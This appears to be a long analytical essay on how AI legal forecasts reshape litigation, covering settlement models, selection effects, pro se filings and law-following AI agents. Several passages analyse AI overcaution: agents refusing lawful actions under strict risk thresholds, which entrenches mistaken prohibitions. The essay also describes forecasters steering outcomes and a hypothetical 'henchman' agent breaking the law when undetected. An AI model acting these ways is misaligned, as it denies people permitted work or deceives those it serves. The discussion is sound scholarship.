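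Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a model can reach a low error by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means pushing the world into a state that is easier to fit. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from using a stable model give no reason to change it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that forecasters generally have an incentive to steer. The usual scoring rules for probability forecasts reward honesty when forecasts have no effect, but when they do, the best-scoring forecast typically differs from the probabilities that result from making it. A client who pays forecasters for accuracy may therefore be rewarding them for influencing the outcome.

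Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when retraining leads to a stable model. They use three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If it is small, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the cases and outcomes.
- γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. If it is above zero, each set of data has one best model.
- β limits how much a change in the data can alter the direction in which training pushes the model.

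Retraining converges on a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For a single published forecast scored by squared error, β equals γ, so the slope of R must be less than 1 in absolute value. The slope is 0.5 in the lawyers' row, where retraining works, and has an absolute value of 1.2 in the weak-claims row, where it fails. Retraining can also work when the condition does not hold. For example, the funders' response jumps, which breaks the limit on sensitivity, but the forecast still settles after one step.

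In the basic theory, releasing the same model always produces the same data, whatever happened before. This assumption fits law badly because if a forecast provokes an appeal and the court makes new law, the precedent remains after the forecast is withdrawn. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, researchers have extended the theory to effects that build up over time, and an account of common-law courts would need a similar extension.

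### Competing forecasters and forced calibration

Several companies may sell forecasts of the same rulings. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies forecasters who all predict one outcome and all affect it, like hedge funds whose trades move the prices they are predicting. In the paper's model, each forecast pushes the outcome away from itself, much as high forecasts attract weak claims in the overtime example. The forecasters reach stable and accurate predictions if they update cautiously enough. But for any fixed speed of updating, a large enough combined influence can produce mathematical chaos, in which forecasts from different starting points keep coming very close together and separating again.

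The combined influence of several companies can keep their forecasts from converging, even when each company has little influence alone. Suppose five companies publish overtime forecasts, and workers respond to the average as the weak-claims row describes. Each company moves the share of wins by only 0.24 points for each point in its own forecast, so if it retrained alone, its forecasts would converge easily. But if all five retrain on the same results at the same time, their forecasts move together and the swings grow just as they did with one company. Piliouras and Yu prove that chaos is possible for one method of updating and a simple form of influence, but their result doesn't establish how likely it is among sellers of legal forecasts.

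In the insurers' row, an honest forecaster seemed to have no forecast it could publish. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that the forecaster can solve this problem if it is allowed to randomise. Suppose the company now gives each worker's claim its own forecast, tossing a coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.5. Insurers fight hard only against the claims marked 0.5, so workers win 20 per cent of those and 80 per cent of the claims marked 0.499, which is 50 per cent overall. Every forecast was also 50 per cent to the nearest percentage point, so the company is perfectly calibrated at that level of rounding.

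That forecast is useless to any individual worker, whose real chance is either 80 or 20 per cent depending on the coin. Perdomo proves that efficient methods can always find forecasts that are calibrated in this sense, however abruptly people react, but he also makes clear that the result may be undesirable. In his own example, the probability of the outcome follows the forecast almost exactly but is one percentage point closer to 50 per cent. A forecaster who randomises between 50 per cent and slightly more is calibrated but explains none of the variation in outcomes. The average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in that example, whereas forecasting 0 or 100 per cent would cut it to 0.01.

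In a court, nearly every claimant would lose if the forecast were 0 and win if it were 1. Both forecasts have the same error, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them. (If the outcome followed the forecast exactly, so that R(p) = p, every forecast would come true. This possibility is central to the worry that law defined by prediction is circular.) Perdomo's guarantee also assumes that forecasts change outcomes but not the mix of cases. That assumption often fails in litigation, because people use forecasts to decide whether to sue.

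### Risk scores in criminal courts

The closest worked example based on real court practice concerns defendants' behaviour. Before sentencing, many US judges receive a report that includes a risk score, a software estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) argues that a high score can help cause the crime it predicts. Its hypothetical defendant is Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record who is arrested with drugs he intended to sell. The software rates him as high risk, so the judge rules out probation and gives him the maximum sentence of five years. A cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man for the gang. The prediction was correct, but in this story he would not have killed anyone if the judge had given him probation.

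For this to happen in practice, scores have to affect sentences and prison has to make some people more likely to reoffend. As evidence about sentences, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite *State v. Loomis*, in which the trial judge mentioned Eric Loomis's scores from a program called COMPAS among the reasons for refusing probation. When Loomis objected, the trial court replied that it would have passed the same sentence without considering the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point out that the scores could still have mattered, because a judge who would be severe with a high score or no score might be lenient with a low one. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to go on considering the scores as one factor among many.

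Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies that found more reoffending among people sent to prison than among similar defendants given other sentences. The difference may reflect signs of risk that judges noticed but that weren't in the researchers' data. Prison could also plausibly increase reoffending through lost jobs, broken family ties and new criminal contacts. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen don't claim to have found a real case like Terrell's, but they argue that one could happen and that the usual checks would miss it. Developers validate a score by comparing it with what defendants later did, so Terrell's score would count as accurate.

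The same process can make an irrelevant fact predictive, such as blue hair in the paper's example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 30 per cent of defendants reoffend after probation and 50 per cent after prison, whatever their hair colour, but judges imprison 80 per cent of those with blue hair and 20 per cent of everyone else. Then 46 per cent of blue-haired defendants reoffend, compared with 34 per cent of the rest. Software trained on these records would correctly predict more reoffending among blue-haired defendants. The difference disappears among defendants who received the same sentence.

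Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want risk software to forecast separately for each possible sentence. If a defendant's risk is 60 per cent after prison and 30 per cent on probation, the judge can see that much of the risk comes from the sentence. They knew of no risk tool that could do this. They don't want courts to stop using the scores, since a judge's private hunch can also change the outcome it predicts and leaves much less to examine. They also accept that a low score could do good by keeping someone out of prison.

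Sellers of legal forecasts could borrow the idea, for example by estimating a worker's chances with and without the accountant's evidence. But a forecast of a ruling predicts the judge's own decision, whereas a risk score predicts what the defendant will do after the judge has acted on the score. The forecast usually affects the decision through the parties, who gather more evidence or give up, although a judge who sees the forecast may also defer to it. A ruling can also bind later courts, so a forecast that changes one decision can change the law for people who never saw the forecast.

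The evidence is also harder to collect. Researchers can usually follow defendants whichever sentence they receive, but when a forecast leads to a settlement or a withdrawn product, there is no ruling to check the forecast against.

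## Which disputes still reach court when both sides see a forecast

In the earlier example of a $100,000 claim, both sides put the claimant's chance of winning at 60 per cent, so they had good reason to settle and save the cost of a trial. They would have gone to court only if their estimates had differed by enough to outweigh that saving. AI can narrow the difference by giving both sides the same forecast. It can also make lawsuits cheaper, which reduces the saving from settling.

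### When a trial is worth its cost

Let a be the claimant's estimate of her chance of winning, b the defendant's estimate of the same chance, and J the amount at stake. Each side pays its own trial costs, C₁ for the claimant and C₂ for the defendant, which is the usual rule in the United States. The claimant expects a trial to bring her aJ − C₁, so she won't settle for less. The defendant expects it to cost him bJ + C₂, so he won't pay more. They go to trial if her minimum is above his maximum:

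aJ − C₁ > bJ + C₂

Collecting the costs on one side gives

(a − b)J > C₁ + C₂

A case goes to trial when the gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds their combined trial costs. If $100,000 is at stake and each side spends $15,000 on a trial, the gap has to be more than 0.30.

Suppose a claimant sues for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. She puts her chance of winning at 70 per cent, so she wants at least $55,000 to settle. The defendant puts her chance at 30 per cent, so he will pay at most $45,000, and they go to trial. If both see a forecast that moves her estimate to 60 per cent and his to 40 per cent, she will take $45,000 and he will pay up to $55,000, so they settle. But if AI also cuts each side's costs to $5,000, her minimum goes back up to $55,000 and his maximum back down to $45,000, so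 they go to trial.

| Situation | Gap between estimates | Combined costs | Gap needed for a trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.4 | $30,000 | 0.30 | Trial |
| Shared forecast | 0.2 | $30,000 | 0.30 | Settlement |
| Shared forecast and cheaper litigation | 0.2 | $10,000 | 0.10 | Trial |

So better forecasting does not necessarily reduce the number of trials. In this example, after the forecast halves the gap, the case returns to court if combined costs fall below $20,000.

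Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs, so an optimistic litigant expects the opponent to pay for the trial. The condition for trial becomes (a − b)(J + C) > C, where C is the combined costs. If each side's costs are $15,000, a gap of 0.23 is enough for a trial.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, trace the settlement condition to William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould, who developed it in the early 1970s. They accept that a case must go to trial if no settlement would suit both sides, but they are less sure that people always settle when both could gain by it. Two litigants with $30,000 to divide may each hold out for most of it and end up at trial.

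Stiglitz cites an unpublished experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm* (2025), which found that forecasts of legal outcomes narrowed the differences between people's beliefs. This gives some support to the second row of the table, but a narrower gap leads to a settlement only if it falls below the threshold, which depends on costs.

At least one court has tried to use the same effect. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, began telling parties earlier which judges would hear their case. According to Stiglitz, the court hoped that better-informed parties would settle and reduce its workload. Judge Edwards said that the early announcement "might lead some parties to settle their claims to avoid certain panels", although he did not believe that the choice of judges affected the result. His remark is evidence of what the court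 expected, but it does not show how many parties settled. Stiglitz concludes more generally that a court that thinks parties are settling too much could name its judges later, even as late as the day of the argument.

Two sides that share a forecast can also settle when it is wrong. Suppose a claimant has a 90 per cent chance of winning $100,000, but she and the defendant both rely on software that puts her chance at 50 per cent. If going to court would cost each side $15,000, they will settle for between $35,000 and $65,000. With an accurate forecast, she would have received at least $75,000. The two sides agree on her chances in both cases, so fast settlements don't show that the forecasts are accurate.

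Sometimes only one side buys the forecast. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* analyses what happens when the software can resolve most of the uncertainty about a trial. A buyer will share good news and keep quiet about bad news, so the other side can infer bad news from silence. Since both sides would end up knowing the likely result, they might as well settle without paying for the forecast. Someone does buy it when the two sides start with different beliefs, because only an actual forecast can bring them to agree. The argument depends on each side knowing that the other has consulted the software. If the defendant doesn't know that the claimant has a forecast, he can't infer anything from her silence.

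### Close cases and the 50 per cent prediction

The settlement condition does not specify in which disputes the two sides will disagree most. George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed an answer in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), one of the most cited articles in American law.

In a simple model, accident cases lie along a line, ordered by how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is a point on this line, and the claimant wins every case beyond it and loses the rest. Both sides know where the standard is, but each judges the defendant's carelessness with some error.

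Klerman and Lee use numbers to show why disputes near the standard are the ones that go to trial. Suppose the claimant thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, while the defendant's estimate is more favourable to himself by one standard deviation, a typical error. She puts her chance of winning at 50 per cent and he puts it at 16. That gap of 34 percentage points is just enough for a trial in the $100,000 example. If both estimates move two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the parties disagree about the facts by as much as before, but she now puts her chance at 2.2 per cent and he puts it at 0.1. They settle because the gap is only about 2 percentage points.

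If both sides get better at judging their cases, perhaps with the help of good software, only disputes very close to the legal standard still produce a large gap between their predictions. About half of those disputes fall on each side of the standard, so claimants win about half the trials. In the model, this happens whether the law is generous or harsh to claimants, because the parties settle all the easy cases either way. Priest and Klein concluded that win rates at trial reveal very little about the law.

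Klerman and Lee think the article's lasting contribution is its more modest claim that disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Nearly every later model of litigation predicts such a selection effect, and most of the evidence supports it. The prediction that claimants will win half their trials has much less support. Priest and Klein offered graphs and informal arguments for it, and Klerman and Lee supplied the first full proofs in 2016. The proofs show that the win rate approaches 50 per cent as the parties' errors approach zero, provided that both sides have the same amount at stake. The number of trials also approaches zero as the errors shrink.

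Priest and Klein thought American courts were already close to this limit, because only about 1 per cent of cases went to trial and they inferred that the rest settled. But judges dispose of many lawsuits without a trial, for example by granting a motion to dismiss. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two thirds, and say it is often 20 per cent or lower in other countries. Most studies find trial win rates other than 50 per cent. Joel Waldfogel's work gives the 50 per cent prediction some support, since he found win rates close to 50 per cent where few cases went to trial (around one in ten) and a wide spread where many did.

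Win rates may therefore still contain some information about the law and the quality of cases. Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession bring weaker discrimination claims because new jobs are harder to find. They found that the win rate at trial fell. If selection were as strong as Priest and Klein believed, the parties would have settled the extra weak claims and the win rate would have stayed the same.

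### Why some one-sided cases go to trial

Priest and Klein assumed that both sides were equally well informed, but often one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose a worker has a $100,000 overtime claim but doesn't know what her employer's records show. Half of such employers have bad records and would lose at trial 80 per cent of the time, while the other half have good records and would lose 20 per cent of the time. A trial costs each side $15,000.

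If the worker demands $35,000, every employer will pay. If she demands just under $95,000, the employers with bad records will pay, because a trial would cost them $95,000 on average. The others will refuse, and she will gain only $5,000 on average from suing them. She chooses the higher demand because it still brings her about $50,000 on average. Only employers with good records then go to trial, and workers win 20 per cent of those cases. Workers would have won 50 per cent if every claim had gone to trial.

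A forecast based on what the worker can see would put her chance of winning at 50 per cent, which she already knew, so the trials would continue. To prevent them, the software would need the employer's records, and an employer whose records would hurt its case has no reason to hand them over until a court orders it to.

Unequal stakes also affect which cases go to trial. A surgeon who loses a malpractice trial may lose patients as well as money, so he will pay extra to settle any claim he might lose and fight only those he is confident of winning. Priest and Klein predicted that claimants would win fewer than half of such trials. The evidence in Klerman and Lee's review is limited. Daniel Kessler and colleagues found that claimants' win rate was 3.8 per cent lower when defendants had more at stake, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Surgeons also know more than their patients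 about what went wrong, and this private information could explain a low win rate in malpractice trials equally well.

A third reason is that some litigants want a precedent. Suppose a union backs the overtime claim, and everyone agrees that the worker has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Settling would save $30,000 in trial costs, but a favourable binding ruling, unlike a settlement, would also help the union's other members. If that ruling is worth V to the union, a 60 per cent chance of getting it is worth 0.6V, which exceeds the $30,000 saving when V is more than $50,000. The claim is then a test case, and a forecast won't lead the two sides to settle, because they already agree about the odds.

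The employer could still pay the union to settle if the employer would lose as much from the precedent as the union would gain, because it would then raise its offer by that amount. A trial is more likely when most of the later claims would be against other employers.

An insurer that defends hundreds of employers has the opposite interest. Suppose a ruling for the employer would save it $100,000 on later claims and a ruling for the worker would cost it $100,000. The worker cares only about her own money. If both sides accept the same forecast and a trial costs each of them $15,000, the insurer will prefer a trial when her chance of winning is below 35 per cent and will settle when it is higher. Above 50 per cent, it will pay more to settle than a defendant facing only this claim would. A more accurate forecast helps the insurer choose which cases to take to trial. Over many claims, binding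 precedents would come mostly from disputes the insurer expected to win, and developers would train later models on them.

### Comparing tried cases with the rest

To measure a selection effect, researchers need some information about the cases that settled, and settlements are usually private. Klerman and Lee think the best test is a study of medical malpractice by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who had access to the files on both settled and tried claims. Medical experts read the files and judged whether there had been an error. Of the claims that involved an error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of those that did not. Looking only at trials would therefore overstate how often patients sue over treatment that involved no error.

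Klerman found another test in thirteenth-century England, where victims could prosecute criminals privately and then settle. For a time, judges began ignoring these settlements and asking juries for a verdict, which probably surprised the parties. Conviction rates differed between the settled and the contested cases, at 82 per cent in one group and 37 per cent in the other.

The main evidence against a large selection effect comes from New York City, where lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have to file a closing statement recording how much the client received. *Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) compared the settlements in these statements with the awards at trial, counting a lost trial as an award of nothing. The average settlement was very close to the average judgment, and the amounts were spread out in much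 the same way. The cases that went to trial may therefore have been typical, but the paper also shows that versions of the standard models, in which selection does occur, can produce the same figures. Tried and settled cases could still differ even though their average payouts match.

Stiglitz uses forecasts to test Priest and Klein's theory, which concerns how the odds looked before the ruling. A calibrated model estimates those odds, whereas a 50 per cent win rate could come from close cases or from an even mix of certain wins and certain losses. In Stiglitz's test on the Supreme Court's October Term 2024, the average forecast probability of reversal was about 0.65. Most forecasts were fairly near the middle, and very few cases looked like certain losses for either side. By area of law, the average ranged from 0.54 in criminal procedure to 0.69 in cases about economic activity. Stiglitz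 thinks the results largely support Priest and Klein, after allowing for the justices' habit of choosing cases they want to reverse.

This support is weaker than it looks because a model with little information also produces forecasts near the middle. A model based only on the fact that the justices reverse 73 per cent of the time would give every case a 0.73 probability of reversal, and it would be well calibrated without identifying any certain losers. The parties might have been much surer of the outcome than the forecasts suggest. Stiglitz's forecasts also use the oral argument, which takes place long after most settlement decisions. And the justices take very few of the cases that losing parties ask them to hear, so the justices, rather than the parties, may have removed the hopeless ones. Stiglitz proposes a better test, which would forecast both the appeals that went on to the Supreme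 Court and those that ended earlier, using only information available for both.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

Priest and Klein took the supply of lawsuits as given and asked which ones would go to trial. Hubbard (2011), in *The Problem of Measuring Legal Change*, points out that a change in the law also changes which disputes people turn into lawsuits. His example is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that many lawyers thought would make it much easier to get a case dismissed at the start. In nearly 13,000 published decisions, claimants defeated about half of the motions to dismiss both before and after the ruling. Judges may not have changed, or they may have become stricter while claimants stopped filing weak cases. To separate the two explanations, Hubbard looked at lawsuits filed before the ruling but decided after it, since those claimants could not have adapted.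 He found no sign that judges were treating their cases differently.

AI could lead to more lawsuits by making them cheaper to bring. Take a weak claim for $100,000 with a 10 per cent chance of success. If a trial costs the claimant $15,000, she would lose $5,000 on average, so the defendant can safely ignore her. If she uses a chatbot instead of a lawyer and spends $2,000, she would gain $8,000 on average. The defendant would still pay $15,000 for his own lawyer and lose an average of $10,000 on the claim, so he might pay up to $25,000 to settle.

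Many more people are now suing in US federal courts without a lawyer ("pro se"). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. The share in which someone represented themselves had been about 11 per cent for two decades, but reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports that people without lawyers filed about 23,000 lawsuits a year from 2005 to 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024, 41,490 in 2025, and 29,323 in 2026 by May.

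The increase is largest in cases that mostly require a clear written account of what happened, such as those about civil rights and consumer credit. Shah and Levy found almost no increase in patent or securities fraud cases. They also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The share flagged as containing AI-written text rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT's release.

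Even so, Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to the tools at once, so there is no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. It notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as courts recovered from the pandemic. Household debt was growing, and in 2025 federal agencies cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law, which may have left people to sue for themselves. It also questions the reliability of AI detectors, especially on legal documents.

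The debt explanation has a weakness, because people who fall behind on their bills usually become defendants. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted only claimants without lawyers and found a similar increase, from 11.3 per cent of cases before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 per cent after it. Their share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release and by three points a year after it. People slowly learning what chatbots can do could produce this gradual acceleration. Several causes arriving one after another could also produce it, and the cuts in federal enforcement came just when filings rose fastest.

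Total filings have changed much less, rising by only 2.9 per cent, from an average of 36,697 a quarter to 37,765, according to Cohen-Sasson. Lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 55 per cent, while lawsuits by people with lawyers fell by 3 per cent. The baseline makes a big difference. Cohen-Sasson compares the years since ChatGPT with an average going back to 2008, while Georgetown Law looks only at 2020 to 2025 and reports that filings by represented parties rose by nearly 8 per cent. The Decoder reports Shah and Levy's estimate that people without lawyers account for 59 per cent of the growth in civil lawsuits.

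These new lawsuits do not look like Priest and Klein's close cases. Claimants without lawyers lost 96 per cent of their cases between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Cohen-Sasson used features of the writing to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. Those complaints cited more legal authorities, but judges dismissed 61 per cent of them, compared with 54 per cent of the others. People who used AI may have started with weaker claims, so the comparison does not show that AI made their complaints worse.

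The lawsuits cost the other side money even when they fail. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 49 per cent in 2025, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, cases of this kind were generating two and a half times as many court filings and orders in their first 180 days as before ChatGPT, partly because there were more cases and partly because there was more activity in each one. If AI saves the claimant $10,000 but the defendant has to spend an extra $10,000 responding to its output, combined costs stay the same and so does the gap needed for a trial, but the range of possible settlements moves up by $10,000, in the claimant's favour.

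All of these figures concern the cost of suing. They show that more people are starting lawsuits, which is consistent with the third row of the settlement table. But most lawsuits end without a trial, and counts of new filings don't show whether forecasts have made litigants more likely to settle.

### What a model learns from the cases that remain

Prediction models learn from court records, so they will contain errors if the disputes that reach court are not representative of all disputes. Suppose that in 1,000 similar disputes, the claimant has a 90 per cent chance of winning in 600, a 50 per cent chance in 200, and a 10 per cent chance in the other 200. Suppose also that the parties settle or drop all but the evenly balanced disputes.

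| Disputes | Claimant's chance | Wins if all went to trial | Actual trials | Recorded wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 540 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **1,000** | **66% on average** | **660** | **200** | **100 (50%)** |

Claimants would have won 66 per cent of the disputes if all had gone to court, but the courts record a win rate of 50 per cent. The records contain no strong or weak claims, so a model trained on them will predict a chance of about 50 per cent for every claimant, unless it can work out from the balanced cases how much stronger evidence would help. A claimant with a 90 per cent chance might then settle for $50,000 when her claim is worth nearly twice that.

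The usual tests will not reveal the problem, because researchers test a model on decided cases that it hasn't seen, and those come from the same 200 trials. The model gives claimants a 50 per cent chance, they win 50 per cent of the time, and it appears perfectly calibrated. It is wrong only about the 800 disputes that never reached a verdict, and most people who consult it will have disputes like those.

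Bad forecasts can sometimes lead to trials that help correct them. If the claimant's lawyer still believes her client has a 90 per cent chance of winning while the defendant trusts the software's forecast of 50 per cent, the gap is 0.4 and they go to trial. The claimant probably wins, which adds a strong claim to the records. Stiglitz imagines a balance in which settlements leave the models short of data, worse forecasts lead people to misjudge their cases, and the resulting trials supply new data. He doubts that this balance would necessarily be healthy. It also requires somebody to disagree with the software. If both sides believe the 50 per cent forecast, they settle and the records don't change.

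The example is extreme, since some strong and weak claims do go to trial in real courts. Suppose one in ten of them did. The courts would then hold 280 trials and record 156 wins, or 56 per cent, which is still well below 66 per cent. But the model would now have examples of every kind of claim. A researcher who knew the trial rates could correct the total by counting each tried strong or weak claim ten times, which would bring the estimate back to 660 wins in 1,000. This works only if the few strong claims that went to trial resemble the many that settled. They may not, because the settlement condition implies that something made those litigants disagree, and it may have been a fact that also affected the result.

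Recent cases cause a further difficulty. Shah and Levy give an example in which half of lawsuits end after six months and half after eighteen. A researcher who collects finished cases filed in the past year will find only the quick ones, and a model trained on them could learn almost nothing about claims strong enough to survive early dismissal. The surge in lawsuits filed without lawyers makes this worse, because so many of those end early. A model that ignores whether the claimant had a lawyer might base a well-represented worker's forecast mostly on cases brought by people without one.

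Settlements could fill some of the gaps. When both sides think a $100,000 claim has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, they will usually settle for about $90,000, so the amount reflects their forecast. New York's closing statements contain such information, but they are confidential. Insurers and large law firms have files of past settlements, so they could train models on disputes that the public record leaves out. A claimant using a model trained only on published rulings would then be bargaining against an opponent with a better forecast.

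## What happens when AI agents obey predicted rulings

By the time two litigants settle, one has usually already done something the other objects to. An AI agent that consults a forecast of the ruling before it acts can prevent the dispute, as when the purchasing agent refuses to order the paper.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed law-following AI in 2025, contrast it with an "AI henchman". Both kinds of agent are loyal to the person they work for, but a henchman obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for that person. Much like Holmes's bad man, it might avoid an easily detected fraud and commit a well-hidden one. A law-following agent would refuse to commit either.

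The proposal is aimed mainly at governments. Officials are often immune from lawsuits, and the threat of prison would not deter an AI agent doing an official's job. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when the law should require private agents to be law-following. They think an agent should sometimes take an action that may be illegal, partly because it is hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts, and partly because legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. They leave open how much legal risk an agent may take, so whoever builds one has to decide, for example by setting a probability of illegality above which the agent refuses.

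### Two ways to find out what the law requires

Under the prediction standard, an agent treats as law whatever a court would probably decide if it heard the case. The agent therefore can't ignore a prohibition just because nobody is likely to sue.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider this option more intuitively appealing. People widely accept that courts have the authority to settle what a disputed law means, and the standard ties the agent to that authority. An agent would not act on its own bizarre reading of a statute, because no court would agree with it. Courts also have to give an answer when the legal materials support several. An agent can use forecasts as a practical guide without assuming that law consists only of forecasts, an assumption that raises a separate worry about circularity.

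Under this standard, an agent working for an official in the executive branch of the US government may have no ruling to predict, because some rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. An agent could also improve its chances in court by bribing the judge or hiding evidence, but that would not make its conduct legal, so its forecasts have to leave such tactics out. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with federal judges who, when state law is unclear, have to guess how the state's highest court would rule. A federal judge could not properly base that guess on one of the state's justices being easy to bribe. Limiting an agent's forecasts in the same way makes the standard more defensible, but no longer purely predictive, because the most accurate forecast would take the bribe into account.

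Under the interpretation standard, an agent acts on the best reading of the legal materials, even if it expects courts to disagree. This works for questions that no court will hear. It also produces reasons that other people can check and keeps the agent from adopting a mistake just because judges are likely to make it. In February 2026, an agent that read the hacking statute as the Ninth Circuit later did would have ordered the printer paper, while an agent following a 70 per cent forecast in Amazon's favour would probably have refused.

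The main objection is that agents might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them in large numbers, which O'Keefe and colleagues think could threaten the stability of the legal order. Another problem is that a model's reading can depend on how someone words the question. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether a satnav counts as a car "accessory". They asked about each scenario in nine ways, such as swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or asking whether the driver was *not* covered. The model reached the same conclusion every time in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

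That figure understates the consistency of the best model, GPT-4, which gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only five scenarios but to eight of the nine in another 63. None of the 15 models was a reasoning model, so current systems may be more consistent. The results also don't support the prediction standard, because Purushothama and colleagues did not ask the models to forecast rulings, and forecasts might depend on wording just as much.

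### A thousand lawyers and one model

Lawyers have always advised clients against doing things that a court would probably forbid, yet the law has continued to develop, partly because lawyers disagree. Suppose 1,000 landlords each ask their own lawyer how likely it is that a new charge is unlawful. The lawyers' estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 70 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 points. If each landlord goes ahead when the estimate is below 50 per cent, about 90 will introduce the charge, and any of them could end up in court. If all 1,000 use AI agents that run on the same model, every agent estimates 70 per cent and no landlord introduces the charge.

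Landlords also differ in how much risk they will accept, and a client can overrule a cautious lawyer. A developer who gives every agent the same risk threshold removes that variation too. Competing models with different thresholds would restore some of it.

Shared models can also make one judge unusually powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change how every law-following agent interprets a rule. After the March 2026 order against Perplexity, agents following the prediction standard might have stopped shopping on any site that objected to them until the Ninth Circuit threw out the order in August. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing these agents should begin before a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. This would reduce the influence of an eccentric judge, though all the agents would still change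 their behaviour at the same time.

### The rental fee: an illustration

In this hypothetical example, AI agents manage most of the rented flats in a state and are considering a $50 fee for renewing a lease. A statute bans some fees, but no court has decided whether it bans this one. The agents all use the same model, which estimates a 70 per cent chance that the fee is unlawful, and they refuse to take any action with an estimated chance above 50 per cent of being unlawful. The model's estimate is too high, because the real chance that a court would rule against the fee is 40 per cent.

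No agent charges the fee, so no tenant complains and no court rules on it. When the developer retrains the model, the court records contain nothing new about the fee, so the forecast stays at 70 per cent.

Suppose the model makes the opposite mistake. It gives a 30 per cent chance that the fee is unlawful when the real chance is 60 per cent, so the agents charge 10,000 tenants a year. If each charge has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a binding ruling, the chance of a ruling is 63 per cent within a year and 99 per cent within five. Whether the court upheld the fee or struck it down, the agents would then have a precedent to follow.

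| Situation | Fees charged each year | Chance that one charge leads to a ruling | Chance of a ruling within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents wrongly expect the fee to be unlawful | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0% |
| Agents wrongly expect it to be lawful | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Agents wrongly expect it to be lawful, and tenants rarely sue | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Agents wrongly expect it to be unlawful, but some landlords charge it anyway | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

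Mistaken prohibitions therefore tend to last longer than mistaken permissions. A strict threshold can have the same effect even when the forecast is accurate. If the agents refused to do anything with more than a 30 per cent chance of being unlawful, they would not charge the fee at a 40 per cent chance, although a court would probably allow it.

The bottom two rows of the table show how the difference can disappear. Few tenants will go to court over $50, and if the lease sends disputes to private arbitration, even a successful claim sets no precedent. An unlawful fee could then survive for decades. The recent growth in lawsuits by people without lawyers might make such claims more common. In the last row, a few landlords who manage their own flats charge the fee despite the forecast, so a court may eventually rule on it.

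Public bodies can correct both kinds of mistake. A consumer protection agency can sue over an unlawful fee even if no tenant complains, and if it has the power to make rules, it can declare a fee lawful before anyone charges it. Landlords can also ask a court for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on their rights before they act. But US federal courts won't answer purely hypothetical questions, and whoever brings the case pays for an answer that every landlord can use. A landlord with 100 flats would gain at most $5,000 a year from winning, which may be much less than the case would cost, so an association of landlords is more likely to bring it.

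### When common practice becomes law

In the rental example, the agents' refusal leaves the statute as unclear as before. In some areas of law, however, a refusal can change the rule, because the rule depends on what people normally do.

In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007), the law professor James Gibson calls this process "doctrinal feedback". His main example is fair use, the US defence that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. He imagines a woman making a documentary about factory closures. A homeless former worker sings two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song for her camera while holding a copy of *Newsweek*. She may well not need permission to use the footage, but fair use is hard to predict. If she were sued and lost, a court could stop the film and award damages far above the price of a licence, so she buys licences anyway.

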